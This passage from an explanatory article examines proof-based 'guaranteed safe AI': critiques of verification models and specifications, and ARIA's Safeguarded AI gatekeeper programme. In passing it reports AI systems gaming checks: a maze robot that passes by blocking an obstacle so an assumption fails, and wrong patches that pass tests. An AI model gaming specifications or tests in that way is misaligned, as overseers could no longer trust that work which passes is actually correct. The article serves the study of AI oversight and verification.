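probability of meeting the specification ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

A proof that covers 1,000 steps holds with a probability of only about 37% if the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, but 99.9% if it is wrong once in a million.

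Some errors in a model of reality are hard to anticipate. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Gédéon and Segerie object to proof-based approaches because a proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a written model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs to predict only the consequences that matter to its plan, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way the plan could do harm. The AI's model might also be a network that nobody can read.

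Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so they suggest listing everything people might plausibly do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This avoids false precision, but the verifier can approve fewer actions as the list grows.

The specification can also differ from what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law and accept that a specification may have to be very accurate when a capable AI is searching for ways to satisfy it. They require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to push for a higher score through extreme solutions. A controller could still pass by making an assumption false, as the robot did when it blocked the obstacle in the maze.

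Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, and that AI could help write better ones. For example, it could find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. They would also start with easier properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

So far, AI seems unreliable at writing correct specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies on checking the plans of language-model agents. When models translated ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually followed the rules of the formal language but often did not have the intended meaning. A proof based on a specification with the wrong meaning would give false assurance. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete the task safely.

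Other critics argue that complete verification is impossible in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that no finite formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once cases can be arbitrarily complex. A case's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit in its title. But a verifier can still be useful if it rejects whatever it can't verify, including some safe actions, and never approves anything unsafe. The theorems therefore limit how much a guaranteed safe AI could be allowed to do, but they don't show that its guarantees would be false.

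The largest test of these ideas is ARIA's £59 million programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. It set out in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. It moved the £18 million set aside for that plan into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

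Dalrymple argues in the interview that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Requiring a proof would have ruled out most of GenProg's wrong patches, if somebody had written a full specification of the software. It would not have helped with the miniF2F problem, where the statement itself was wrong. Ammann acknowledges this limit, writing that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. Part of the programme's money goes to tools that would point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

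The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where there is some evidence that proofs hold up in practice. In an earlier project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing those proofs took a lot of human work, which ARIA hopes AI can reduce. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs, and to state clearly which attacks they have assumed. A separate team then tries to break each system, including in ways its builders did not think to rule out.
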